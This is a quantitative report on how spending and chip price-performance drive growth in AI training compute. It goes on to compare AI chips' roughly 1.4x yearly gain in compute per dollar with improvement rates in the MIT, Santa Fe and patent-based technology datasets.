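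For the 25 largest systems since late 2015, the 2023 analysis found much slower cost growth, at 1.6x a year (1.3–2.5x). Epoch AI noted that the two AlphaGo systems flattened this trend too. Extrapolating it gave a cost of $80 million for a large run by 2030. GPT-4, released less than two months after the analysis, cost an estimated $40 million, and frontier runs now cost about $500 million. A separate forecast in the same analysis, adjusted by judgement, was closer, at $380 million for 2025. The rule for choosing models again made a difference, as Cottier and colleagues' cost trend also became flatter when they later selected models by distance from the compute trend, as in the 2023 analysis, instead of taking the top ten.

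### The 2026 figure of 3.5x

The 2.4x figure describes a period that ended in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still listed it in September 2025, but by November 2026 Epoch AI's dashboard showed training costs rising 3.5x a year. The 3.5x figure appears beside the 5x growth in compute for frontier language models since 2020 and presumably covers the same period. Epoch AI gives no sample, method or margin of error for it.

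Epoch AI may have calculated the 3.5x growth in cost by dividing growth in compute by growth in price-performance. Dividing 5x by 3.5x gives 1.43x, which is close to common estimates of growth in price-performance. However, the figures would also match if compute and cost had been measured independently and both trends were correct. Without knowing the method, we can't count the 3.5x as independent evidence about compute per dollar.

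Estimates for individual models offer a rough test. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of developing GPT-3 at $4 million and that of GPT-4 at $90 million. This is a 22-fold increase in 2.8 years, or about 3x a year, while training compute rose 68-fold. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the most expensive run to date, and finds that its cost rose roughly ten-fold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is 2x a year over the whole period, or 2.7x a year up to July 2025 if Grok 4 set the record then.

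These comparisons suggest that costs grew about 3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, between the 2.4x and the 3.5x. They depend on three models, each with an uncertain cost. Company-wide computing bills have grown at similar rates, 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic according to Epoch AI, but those bills cover far more than training runs.

Spending's share of log growth in compute is steadier than the growth rate. It was 74% from GPT-3 to GPT-4. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute rose 24-fold, and if cost rose ten-fold, spending's share was about 73%. This calculation doesn't use dates, so uncertainty about when the cost record was set doesn't affect it.

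### Three versions of the split

Pilz and colleagues provide a third estimate of spending, based on supercomputers. They used the price reported by a system's owner if available, and otherwise multiplied chip prices by the same server and network factors as Cottier and colleagues. They then subtracted 15% for the discounts that large buyers negotiate. The hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9x a year from 2019 to 2025 (90% interval 1.8–2.1x). The most expensive system, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion.

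Each estimate of cost growth can be set against an estimate of compute growth:

| Compute | Growth | Cost | Growth | Remainder | Log share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | 4.4x | Frontier runs, 2015–2023, amortized | 2.4x | 1.83x | 59% |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | Training costs, Epoch AI's 2026 figure | 3.5x | 1.43x | 78% |
| Leading supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5x | Hardware purchase | 1.9x | 1.32x | 70% |

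The remainder, growth in compute per dollar, is the growth factor of compute divided by that of cost. For the supercomputers, it is 2.5 / 1.9, or 1.32. Spending accounts for most of the growth in all three versions, but the remainder varies considerably. At 1.83x a year, compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 20 in five years, compared with about 4 at 1.32x.

The 59% share is the least reliable because its compute trend covers notable models of every size since 2010, while its cost trend covers only frontier models since late 2015. Using the growth rate of frontier compute since 2018, 4.2x a year, hardly changes the result, with a remainder of 1.75x and a spending share of 61%. But that rate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With them, frontier compute grew 3.3x a year, and dividing by the same 2.4x gives a remainder of 1.38x and a spending share of 73%. Including these two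 2017 systems therefore raises the share by 12 percentage points, and the compute and cost trends must either both include them or both exclude them.

The cost trend is uncertain too. Spending's share of the 4.4x growth would be 47% if costs grew 2.0x, the bottom of their 90% interval, and 72% if they grew 2.9x, the top. Excluding models with TPU estimates gives cost growth of 3.0x, a spending share of 74% and a remainder of 1.47x, although a strict comparison would also exclude those models from the compute trend.

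The two trends in the supercomputer split are better matched because they come from the same machines. But the split counts only peak speed at 16-bit precision, so it misses any gains from 8-bit arithmetic and higher utilization. Changing number formats added about 1.1x a year to the performance of company-owned systems. If the same applied to the leading systems as a whole, their growth not explained by spending would rise to about 1.46x a year, close to the 1.43x for language models.

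### Purchase cost and amortized cost

Supercomputer costs also grew more slowly than training costs, at 1.9x a year against 2.4x, mainly because a purchase price doesn't depend on how long a run lasts. Suppose a developer trains one model for 50 days and the next for 100 days on the same cluster. The second run uses twice the compute and has nearly twice the amortized cost, but the cluster's purchase price is the same. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training time grew 1.4x a year. Multiplying 1.9x by 1.4x gives 2.7x, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

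Their second reason, rising staff costs, cannot apply to the 2.4x figure, which covers only hardware and energy. Cottier and colleagues counted staff costs separately, for four models.

Compute per dollar can be measured as training compute divided by amortized cost, or as a machine's speed divided by its purchase cost. Mixing the two measures produces a large error. Dividing the 4.2x annual growth in frontier training compute by the 1.9x growth in supercomputer purchase cost would suggest that compute per dollar rose 2.2x a year, but much of that would come from longer runs, which increase training compute without increasing the purchase price.

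Even for the same kind of cost, the growth rate depends on the sample. Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase cost of the hardware used for frontier runs grew 2.5x a year (2.1–3.0x), based on 40 estimates up to 2023. The leading supercomputers include government machines, whose performance grew only 1.9x a year, compared with 2.7x for company systems. Government budgets probably slow the growth in supercomputer costs as well.

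### Why the remainder is more than better chips

The remainder includes everything that changes compute without changing estimated cost by the same factor. Better chips are the largest part, but other technical improvements can also raise it by increasing utilization. If better software lets a cluster spend 40% of its time at full speed instead of 33%, the same hardware and electricity yield about 20% more training compute.

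Errors in hardware prices cause errors in the estimated growth of performance per dollar, because it is calculated as what remains after accounting for spending. Summit, the leading system in January 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus had 57 times its performance for 35 times its cost, which implies that performance per dollar grew only 1.08x a year. But Summit's buyer, a US national laboratory, reportedly got close to 50% off its GPUs. A V100 sold for $11,458 in 2018, and applying the standard formula to Summit's 27,648 V100s gives a cost of about $550 million. Changing only Summit's cost to that figure raises the estimated growth to about 1.27x a year.

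A smaller discrepancy comes from inflation. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) reports the training costs in 2023 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index. Pilz and colleagues used 2025 dollars and a producer price index for data processing and hosting. Of these two differences, only the index can affect the growth rate. If one index rose three percentage points a year faster than the other, switching to it would raise the supercomputer remainder from 1.32x to about 1.36x.

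Compute per dollar also varies widely between training runs from around the same time. Epoch AI lists PolyNet, an image-recognition model from November 2016, at 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and $600, and MoE-Multi, a language model published two months later, at 9.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and $4,000. PolyNet got about 4.5 times as much compute per dollar. Chips did not get worse in those two months, but the developers may have used different hardware or achieved different utilization, and either estimate may be wrong. A trend over many models averages out some of this noise, but it does not remove the effect of a gradual shift in the kinds of hardware developers use.

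### Matching the money to the machines

The physical factors limit how large the remainder can plausibly be. A dollar buys more training compute if chips become faster, if training uses more of their speed, or if an hour on a chip becomes cheaper. In frontier runs since 2018, speed per chip grew 1.41x a year and utilization grew about 1.1x, for a combined 1.55x. For compute per dollar to have grown 1.83x, the cost of a chip-hour would have had to fall about 15% a year.

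Nvidia's prices rose instead. From the P100 to the A100, the speed of its leading GPU at 16-bit precision rose about 16-fold and the price 2.6-fold. On a log scale, the price increase was roughly a third of the speed increase. Older chips can be cheaper to use, as the depreciated A100s were for GPT-4, but that saving would have to grow every year to affect the trend. Even starting in 2017, when speed per chip grew 1.6x a year, the two factors give only 1.76x. The 1.83x is therefore probably too high, and the mismatch between its two samples is enough to explain why.

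For supercomputers, the physical and financial splits can be reconciled exactly because they use the same systems. Performance grew at a log rate of 0.92 a year, with 0.47 from more chips and 0.45 from faster chips. But cost per chip also rose about 1.2x a year, a log rate of 0.17, so that much of the gain from faster chips came from spending more on each one. Adding this 0.17 to the 0.47 from more chips gives 0.64 for spending, or 70% of the total. The remaining 0.27 is growth in performance per dollar.

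The same reasoning applies approximately to training runs. More chips and longer training together made up 73% of the growth explained by the three physical factors, and nearly all of that is spending. Speed per chip made up the other 27%. If none of the extra speed came from paying more per chip, spending's share would be 73%. If the cost per chip rose 1.2x a year, as it did for supercomputers, the share would be 87%. Including the uncertain growth in utilization lowers these figures to about 68% and 81%.

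The 78% share from Epoch AI's latest figures is within this range, as are the 73% and 74% from the comparisons of individual models. The supercomputer share of 70% is slightly lower than most of these, as expected for a measure that leaves out longer runs. Spending has therefore probably accounted for 70–80% of the growth in frontier training compute since about 2018, and compute per dollar has grown roughly 1.3x to 1.5x a year.

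## Measuring how much more computing a dollar of AI chips buys

The cost split leaves growth in compute per dollar as a remainder, somewhere between 1.3x and 1.8x a year. A more direct method is to divide the speed of AI chips by their price. The result, called price-performance, doesn't depend on estimates of particular training runs, but it does vary with which chips are included, how their speed is rated and which kind of price is used.

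### What the average dollar bought

Epoch AI's series from 2026 covers 24 chips sold between 2023 and 2025 by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance per chip × units sold) / sum of (price per chip × units sold)

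Spending is in 2025 dollars and covers the chip but not its server. Performance is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or twice as many 8-bit ones, so its rating is nearly 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second either way.

Price times units is spending, so the result is an average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. Two product lines from the last quarter of 2024 show the effect. Buyers spent $19.6 billion on H100s and the similar H200s, and $7.7 billion on the GB200, from Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. If an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the older chips scored 0.90 that quarter and the GB200 scored 1.72:

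(19.6 × 0.90 + 7.7 × 1.72) / (19.6 + 7.7) = 1.13

A simple average of the two scores would be 1.31. Three months later, spending had shifted to $8.7 billion on the older chips and $19.8 billion on the GB200, and the weighted average had risen by a third, to 1.50, although the GB200 had not improved. A small part of the rise came from a lower assumed price for the H100, and the rest came from buyers switching to the GB200.

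Across all 24 chips, performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, growth would be 45% a year.

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled yearly as Blackwell chips took over. Growth had slowed again by the last quarter of 2025, when performance per dollar was up 2.5% on the quarter before. Because the series is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, the fitted line is steeper than the overall rise, which is 1.40x a year when comparing only the first and last quarters.

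Epoch AI calculated the interval by resampling the 12 quarters, but most of the growth comes from the arrival of Blackwell. Three years with one major change of generation are weak evidence of how often such changes happen, so the interval understates the uncertainty about the long-run rate.

### The effect of number formats

Comparing chips released nine years apart avoids the problem of the short period. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in mid-2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch. Epoch AI rates its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is average growth of 1.49x a year.

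The match with the 2023–2025 trend is less reassuring than it looks, because both figures depend on how the GB300 handles 4-bit numbers. According to Nvidia's specifications for a rack of 72, each GB300 can perform 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 5,000 trillion 8-bit ones. (The published speeds are twice as high because they assume the chip can skip half the numbers as zeros.) Multiplying trillions of operations a second by the number of bits gives a rating of 40,000 in both cases. At 4 bits, the chip can perform 15,000 trillion operations a second, which gives a rating of 60,000. Only the higher rating is consistent with a 200-fold improvement on the P100.

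The older GB200 is rated at 40,000 in all three formats. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* notes that the GB300 has better memory and 4-bit speed, but its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are unchanged. A developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits therefore pays more for the newer chip without gaining any peak speed. IFP, a US think tank, thought some developers might use Blackwell's low-precision features in 2026, but had not yet seen evidence of anyone doing so at scale.

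The nine-year comparison changes considerably with the number format. The P100 could perform 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the shortest format it supported in hardware.

| How speed is counted | GB300 speed relative to P100 | Relative speed per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations on both chips | 130x | 24x | 1.42x |
| Best rating in operations × bits | 200x | 37x | 1.49x |
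| 16-bit on the P100, 8-bit on the GB300 | 260x | 48x | 1.54x |
| 16-bit on the P100, 4-bit on the GB300 | 790x | 140x | 1.73x |

Measuring speed in a fixed number format gives the lowest growth, because it excludes the speed gained by using shorter numbers. Multiplying operations by their bit length also excludes most of that gain, except where a chip is unusually fast in one format, as the GB300 is. Counting every operation equally gives the highest growth. Researchers count training compute this way, so the third row best describes a developer who has moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training.

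*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), criticises "Huang's law", a popular trend named after Nvidia's chief executive, for mixing number formats. In one version, the law refers to a 1,000-fold gain in chip speed between 2016 and 2024. That figure compares 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations on a Blackwell chip, and assumes the newer chip can skip zeros. The shorter format accounts for a factor of four and skipping zeros for a factor of two. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold.

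The same problem can arise in a simple comparison of two chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 and performed 17 times as much computation per dollar. For both figures to be right, the H100 would have to be about 100 times as fast, but it is only 52 times as fast when both chips use 16-bit numbers. The 17-fold figure is therefore probably based on the H100's speed in a shorter number format. At 16 bits, the gain in computation per dollar is about nine-fold.

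The gain from shorter number formats cannot continue for long, because the same overview finds little or no room to go below the 8 or 4 bits now in use. Performance measured in a fixed format is therefore a better guide to improvement that can be repeated. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses 32 bits throughout, but developers now mostly train with shorter numbers and get higher speeds than it records.

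### Whose price

Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. In its notes on chip sales, Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the Blackwell GPU inside the GB200, costs about $6,400 to produce. Nvidia's chief executive had said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and the series prices these at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, about $4,100 for Google's TPU v6e and $4,000 for Amazon's Trainium2.

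These prices make the two chips look very cost-effective. At the end of 2025, the TPU v6e scored 5.9 and Trainium2 scored 4.4 on the scale where an H100 scores 1, while the GB300 scored 2.3. Much of the difference is profit, since the TPU v6e provides 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as the GB200 in the series, but only about 1.5 times as much as a B200 when both are priced at their estimated production cost.

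A constant margin would not affect growth, but the two cheap chips entered the series in 2024, and spending on them raised the figures for later quarters. They never accounted for more than 9% of spending, yet excluding them and refitting the trend to Epoch AI's quarterly figures lowers growth from 49% to 40% a year. Keeping them but rating the GB300 by its 8-bit or 16-bit speed also gives 40%, and making both changes gives 30%.

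Google and Amazon really do pay less for their chips, so including those chips in the average isn't an error. But saving money by avoiding Nvidia's margin is not a technical improvement. Export rules can also move the average without any change in the underlying technology. In late 2024, a tenth of spending went on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US limits on sales to China. It scored 0.32, and without it the quarter's average would have been 1.40 instead of 1.29.

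List prices add a different error, because large buyers negotiate discounts. If discounts grow over time, list prices make progress look too slow. Epoch AI mostly uses reported transaction prices, and lowers the H100's price from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. That decline raises measured growth, and a series based on launch prices would miss it. Epoch AI uses a single price for every other chip, so its series may omit some later price cuts.

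### Earlier estimates and the choice of chips

Before it had sales data, Epoch AI fitted trends to lists of chips, counting each model once. Its *Trends in GPU price-performance* examined 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, many of them for gaming, and rated them mainly by 32-bit speed. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 1.33x a year. It grew 1.40x a year for the 26 GPUs known to have been used in AI research, but Epoch AI suspected that this growth was faster because laboratories had started buying better GPUs. A sales-weighted average also cannot separate improvements in the chips available from changes in which chips buyers choose.

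Counting only the best-value GPU each month gave slower growth, 1.26x a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that computing per dollar grew slightly more slowly among the fastest GPUs, because their prices rose most steeply. A series that tracks the best chip available jumps when a new chip comes out, while the average across chips purchased catches up later. The two should grow at similar rates over several chip generations, but their growth rates over three years depend heavily on timing.

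Many writers still quote the estimate in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), which covers leading data-centre GPUs. To price each GPU, Epoch AI divided the launch price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusted the result with a producer price index for the data industry. Epoch AI later revised the estimate to 37% a year, and by November 2026 its dashboard had replaced this with the sales-weighted 49%.

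The two estimates use different methods and data, so the increase from 30% to 49% doesn't show that progress sped up by that much. The older estimate includes server costs, weights all chips equally and ends before Blackwell. The newer one covers only chips, weights them by spending, adjusts for inflation using consumer prices and includes chips priced near cost.

Del Sozzo and colleagues offer another explanation for the low figure. They studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, about two thirds of which had usable prices, and found that computing per dollar grew 41% a year at 16 bits and 31% at 32 bits. They argue that Epoch AI's dataset of about 170 devices gave too much weight to rarely used chips. They also object that Epoch AI fitted separate trends to ordinary processing circuits and tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. Both take up space on a chip, so Nvidia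 can include less of one to fit more of the other, and separate trends miss the gain from doing so.

The 41% figure includes a one-time gain from the switch to 16-bit arithmetic. GPUs before 2016 had no hardware for it, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use their 32-bit speeds instead. But they don't adjust prices for inflation, which averaged about 2.5% a year. Doing so would raise the 16-bit figure to about 44% and the 32-bit figure to about 34%.

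| Estimate | Chips | Price used | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs, counted equally | Chip | 1.33x |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | Chip with its share of a server | 1.30x |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs at 16 bits | Chip, without inflation adjustment | 1.41x |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 24 chips, weighted by spending | Chip | 1.49x |

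### Servers, rental and achieved speed

Including the server always lowers performance per dollar, but it changes the growth rate only if server costs rise faster or slower than chip prices. Recent figures suggest they have risen more slowly. Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU. A GB200 rack with 72 GPUs costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or about $46,500 per GPU, and each GPU is eight times as fast as an A100 at 16 bits. Speed per dollar therefore grew 1.38x a year over about four and a half years, before adjusting for inflation. With chip prices alone, about $15,000 and $37,000, the growth is 1.30x a year. Part of the difference arises because the A100 server price is a list price, while the GB200 rack price is what large customers actually pay.

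Data on whole supercomputers suggest the opposite. Pilz and colleagues' figures, which include the networks that connect servers, imply that computing per dollar grew 1.32x a year. But their data end in early 2025, when few of the leading systems had Blackwell chips.

Renting costs more than buying, but estimates of frontier training costs grew at nearly the same rate whether they used rental or purchase prices. The choice of price can matter more over shorter periods, because a shortage may raise the rent on a chip bought long before.

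All the direct estimates use peak speed, which manufacturers quote at a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly. If utilization is rising by 1.1x a year, as the limited evidence suggests, achieved speed per dollar is growing faster than peak speed per dollar. Slow memory could have the opposite effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data) per dollar rose only about 8% a year, so a program that mostly waits for data gains much less from new chips than their peak speeds suggest.

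Peak speed has recently understated progress in running models, as opposed to training them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6x in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6x. The estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips, which have improved at different rates from arithmetic. It covers total capacity, not capacity per dollar, and has little bearing on training.

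### A rate to compare with other technologies

A rate for comparison with batteries or solar cells should cover several generations of chips, use inflation-adjusted prices, keep the number format as constant as possible, and exclude gains that come only from a change of supplier. The best-supported figure on these criteria is about 1.4x a year, a log rate of 0.34. Comparing the GB300 with the P100 gives 1.42x at 16 bits, and Del Sozzo and colleagues' results give 1.34x to 1.44x after adjusting for inflation.

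A reasonable range is 1.3x to 1.5x a year, or log rates of 0.26 to 0.41. Growth near the bottom of the range is plausible if recent gains owe much to 4-bit arithmetic and cheaper suppliers. Epoch AI's 1.49x is near the top, and it remains the best estimate of something narrower, the yearly growth in rated performance per average dollar from 2023 to 2025. Its upper limit of 1.66x reflects the sudden arrival of Blackwell, and none of the longer series supports that rate over a decade or more.

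## Checking what technology improvement datasets count

Each year, AI chips provide about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar as the year before. Comparing that rate with progress in batteries or solar panels is fair only if researchers measured those technologies in a similar way. There are three large collections of such rates. A group at MIT measured the performance of 30 technologies, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute gathered the costs of more than 60 products, and the MIT group later used patents to predict rates for 1,757 kinds of technology. None of the three counts total output or total spending as improvement.

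### Fitting a line to record-setters

Christopher Magee's group at MIT divides technology into domains, each a set of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Batteries, capacitors and flywheels all store energy, but they form three domains because they rely on different science. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) covers 28 domains, and the group later added permanent magnets and hybrid corn. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the metrics and rates for all 30, along with 398 performance measurements.

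To find a domain's rate, the researchers first choose a metric for what the technology does. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, explain that the metric should include the factors that affect buyers' decisions, and their example is watts per dollar for solar panels. The researchers then collect performance figures from scientific articles, magazines and industry reports, plot the natural logarithm of performance against the year, and fit a straight line. The slope of the line, k, is the improvement rate:

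performance after t years = initial performance × e^(k × t)

Where a series is long enough, they fit the line only to data from 1976 onwards, to match the period of their patent data.

The line is fitted only to products that outperformed everything before them. If the best new batteries in four successive years stored 100, 120, 110 and 150 watt-hours per kilogram, the fit would leave out the third, because a battery that stored 120 already existed. The rate therefore describes the best available technology, not the average product people buy. For AI chips, the closest equivalent is a trend in the best-value chip on the market, whereas Epoch AI's 1.49x is an average over all spending.

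A series that includes only record highs can never fall, so a technology that got worse would appear to stand still. Including only record highs also makes a straight line fit more easily, since every point is higher than the one before. The fitted lines explain at least 73% of the variation in every domain, but that is less impressive for fuel cells and industrial 3D printing, which have five measurements each.

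### The rule for metrics

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, define performance as "intensive" and give energy density as an example. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, explain that a metric combines a technology's useful outputs with a resource that matters to its users, such as cost, volume or mass. Performance is then "expressed per unit of resource considered".

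Eleven of the 30 domains show the range of metrics and rates:

| Technology | Metric | Period of data | Log rate | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 0.012 | 1.01x |
| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 1.03x |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 0.057 | 1.06x |
| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 1.07x |
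| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 1970–2011 | 0.092 | 1.10x |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 1.10x |
| Fuel cells | Kilowatts per dollar | 1970–1996 | 0.144 | 1.15x |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 0.293 | 1.34x |
| Magnetic data storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre | 1970–2003 | 0.319 | 1.38x |
| MRI scanners | Resolution per second per dollar | 1980–2006 | 0.475 | 1.61x |
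| Optical telecommunication | Kilobits per second × kilometres, per million dollars | 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 1.92x |

Hybrid corn improved the most slowly of the 30 technologies, and optical telecommunication the fastest. Barry, Triulzi and Magee collected the corn data for *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) from field trials described in patents and from yields in US states. At corn's exponential rate of 0.012 a year, yields would rise by about 26% over the 19 years of data. At optical telecommunication's rate of 0.651 a year, performance would rise about 9,000-fold in 14 years. But those 14 years ended in 2002, so the rate is not evidence that fibre-optic links have improved as quickly since then.

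### Why "65% a year" means 1.92x

The MIT papers usually print these slopes as percentages, which makes them easy to misread. Basnet and Magee give a range of 3 to 65 percent a year for the 27 or 28 domains they consider. The 65 percent is the log rate for optical telecommunication multiplied by 100. Performance in that domain grew by a factor of e^0.651, or 1.92, a year, an increase of 92 percent.

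The figures for fuel cells confirm this reading. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* lists the fuel cell rate as 14.40%, while Triulzi and Magee give the slope as 0.144. A slope of 0.144 means that performance rises 15.5% a year, so the 14.40% cannot be the ordinary annual increase. These papers would list the 1.4x annual growth of AI chips as 34% a year, not 40%.

### Metrics that fit the rule badly

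Seventeen of the 30 metrics measure output per unit of cost, mass or volume, as the rule requires. Six others are harder to classify. Two of them divide by a different scarce resource, land for hybrid corn and scanning time for CT scanners. The metric for superconductors, by contrast, is just the temperature below which a material loses its electrical resistance. The remaining seven metrics measure the whole output of one device or connection, with no resource in the denominator:

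| Technology | Metric | Log rate | What could raise it without better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger aircraft | Passenger-miles per hour | 0.122 | A larger aircraft |
| Electric power transmission | Watts × kilometres | 0.149 | A longer or higher-capacity line |
| Electronic computation | Computations per second | 0.330 | A larger or more expensive computer |
| LED lighting | Lumens per lamp | 0.362 | More LEDs in each lamp |
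| Processor chips | Transistors per die | 0.363 | A larger piece of silicon |
| Memory chips | Transistors per die | 0.432 | A larger piece of silicon |
| Wireless communication | Kilobits per second | 0.504 | More radio spectrum |

These metrics have the same weakness as load per truck, because a bigger or more expensive unit can score higher. The group's papers are inconsistent on this point. Basnet and Magee (2016) define performance as intensive but also describe transistors per die as a measure of it.

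Five of the seven are among the ten fastest domains, so the metrics at the top of the ranking deserve the most caution. Comparing the two lighting entries, for example, can mislead because they use different metrics. Incandescent lighting has a log rate of 0.045, measured in light per dollar, and LED lighting has a log rate of 0.362, measured in light per lamp. LEDs appear to have improved eight times as fast, but an unknown part of the gap may come from lamps that contain more LEDs.

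For AI, the most important of these entries is electronic computation. Its 19 measurements run from 1943 to 2007, and Triulzi and Magee describe its metric as computations per second, without mentioning dollars. They credit the data to Benson and Magee's 2015 paper. When Benson and Magee explain how to build a metric, they give watts per dollar for solar panels but no unit for computation, and they refer readers to Magee and colleagues for details of the domains.

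The unit for computation in Triulzi and Magee's table may be missing a dollar sign, since the table has other mistakes in its units. For example, it lists the unit for superconductors as "1/deg K", a number that would fall as superconductors improved. But both the description and the unit for computation omit cost, while the entries for genome sequencing and electrical telecommunication include it in both places. As published, the metric is therefore a computer's speed, not its speed per dollar. The rate of 0.33 overstates the improvement in computing per dollar if record-setting computers became more expensive over the period, and understates it if they became cheaper.

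None of the seven metrics rises just because people buy more units, but what counts as a unit is debatable. Someone who treats a whole AI cluster as one computer could cite the computation entry as a precedent.

### The Santa Fe cost records

The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database measures progress by cost alone. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used the database's records for 62 technologies to test formulas for predicting costs. The paper defined progress as a fall in the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. To qualify, a technology needed at least ten consecutive years of data on both unit cost and production, and a unit that kept the same function throughout.

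Cost per unit is the inverse of units per dollar, so the measure is intensive. If the cost of a transistor falls at a log rate of 0.50 a year, the number of transistors a dollar buys grows at the same log rate, or 1.65x a year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies, most of them from the same database. They calculated the change in the logarithm of cost from each year to the next and took the average. The intermediate years cancel out, so the result depends only on the first and last values:

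average yearly change = (log of final cost − log of initial cost) / number of years

For example, a product whose cost halves in seven years has a rate of −0.099, regardless of its cost in the years between, but in the MIT method every record-setter affects the slope.

Cost fell at a log rate of 0.84 for DNA sequencing, 0.58 for hard disks, 0.50 for transistors, 0.45 for DRAM (a type of computer memory), 0.10 for solar panels and 0.02 for milk. The faster rates tend to be more erratic. DNA sequencing has only 12 yearly changes, with a standard deviation of 0.83. If those changes are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.24, so the true rate could easily be 0.6 or 1.1.

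Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, corn, petrol and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity had risen at a log rate of 0.13. The remaining 53 all improved, so a comparison with them alone exaggerates how fast the typical technology improves. The sample is also unbalanced, since 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals, many with data from a single book published in 1972.

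Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* plots the full set in units chosen to fit the chart, so readers can compare how steeply the lines fall but not how high they are.

A constant unit can also hide improvement. Farmer and Lafond point out that television sets became much better, which the cost of one set does not reflect. Similarly, a transistor in a modern chip performs very differently from the separate components of the 1960s. Some of the records are also prices rather than costs, so a change in profit margins can look like a technical change, as it can for AI chips.

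### How much the choice of resource matters

Basnet and Magee report that improvement rates differ widely between domains but not between metrics for the same domain. If that were always true, it would not matter whether a dataset used cost, mass or volume. Comparing the rates for technologies that appear in both the MIT and Santa Fe collections is a rough test of this claim.

The collections give similar rates for solar panels (0.095 and 0.10), and both measure them in dollars. Their rates for memory chips are also similar, although MIT counts transistors per die (0.432) and Santa Fe counts cost (0.45). For processors, MIT's rate of 0.363 is lower than the rate at which the cost of a transistor fell, 0.50. So although transistors per die is a poor measure of improvement per dollar, larger dies don't seem to have made MIT's chip rates much too high.

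The agreement is much worse for data storage. Capacity per cubic centimetre on magnetic disks grew at a log rate of 0.319, or 1.38x a year, while the cost of hard disk storage fell at 0.58, or 1.79x a year. Both datasets measure wind turbines in dollars, but the improvement rate is 0.092 in the MIT data and only 0.04 in the Santa Fe data, which cover Danish turbines.

Some of these differences reflect the time periods covered rather than the metrics used. Genome sequencing has a rate of 0.293 in the MIT series, which ends in 2004, and 0.84 in Farmer and Lafond's series, which covers 2001 to 2013. Still, the figures for storage and wind differ so much that a single published rate is a poor guide to a technology's progress. The best comparisons for AI chips per dollar are technologies also measured per dollar, ideally over a long period.

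### Predicting rates from patents

The largest collection contains no new measurements of performance. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sought rates for fields without long performance records. They began with 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015, which examiners had sorted under both a US and an international classification. They paired every class in one system with every class in the other and treated the patents that belonged to both as one domain. For example, the US class for internal-combustion engines and the international class for combustion engines share about 20,000 patents. After removing tiny and accidental overlaps, they had 1,757 domains containing 97% of the patents.

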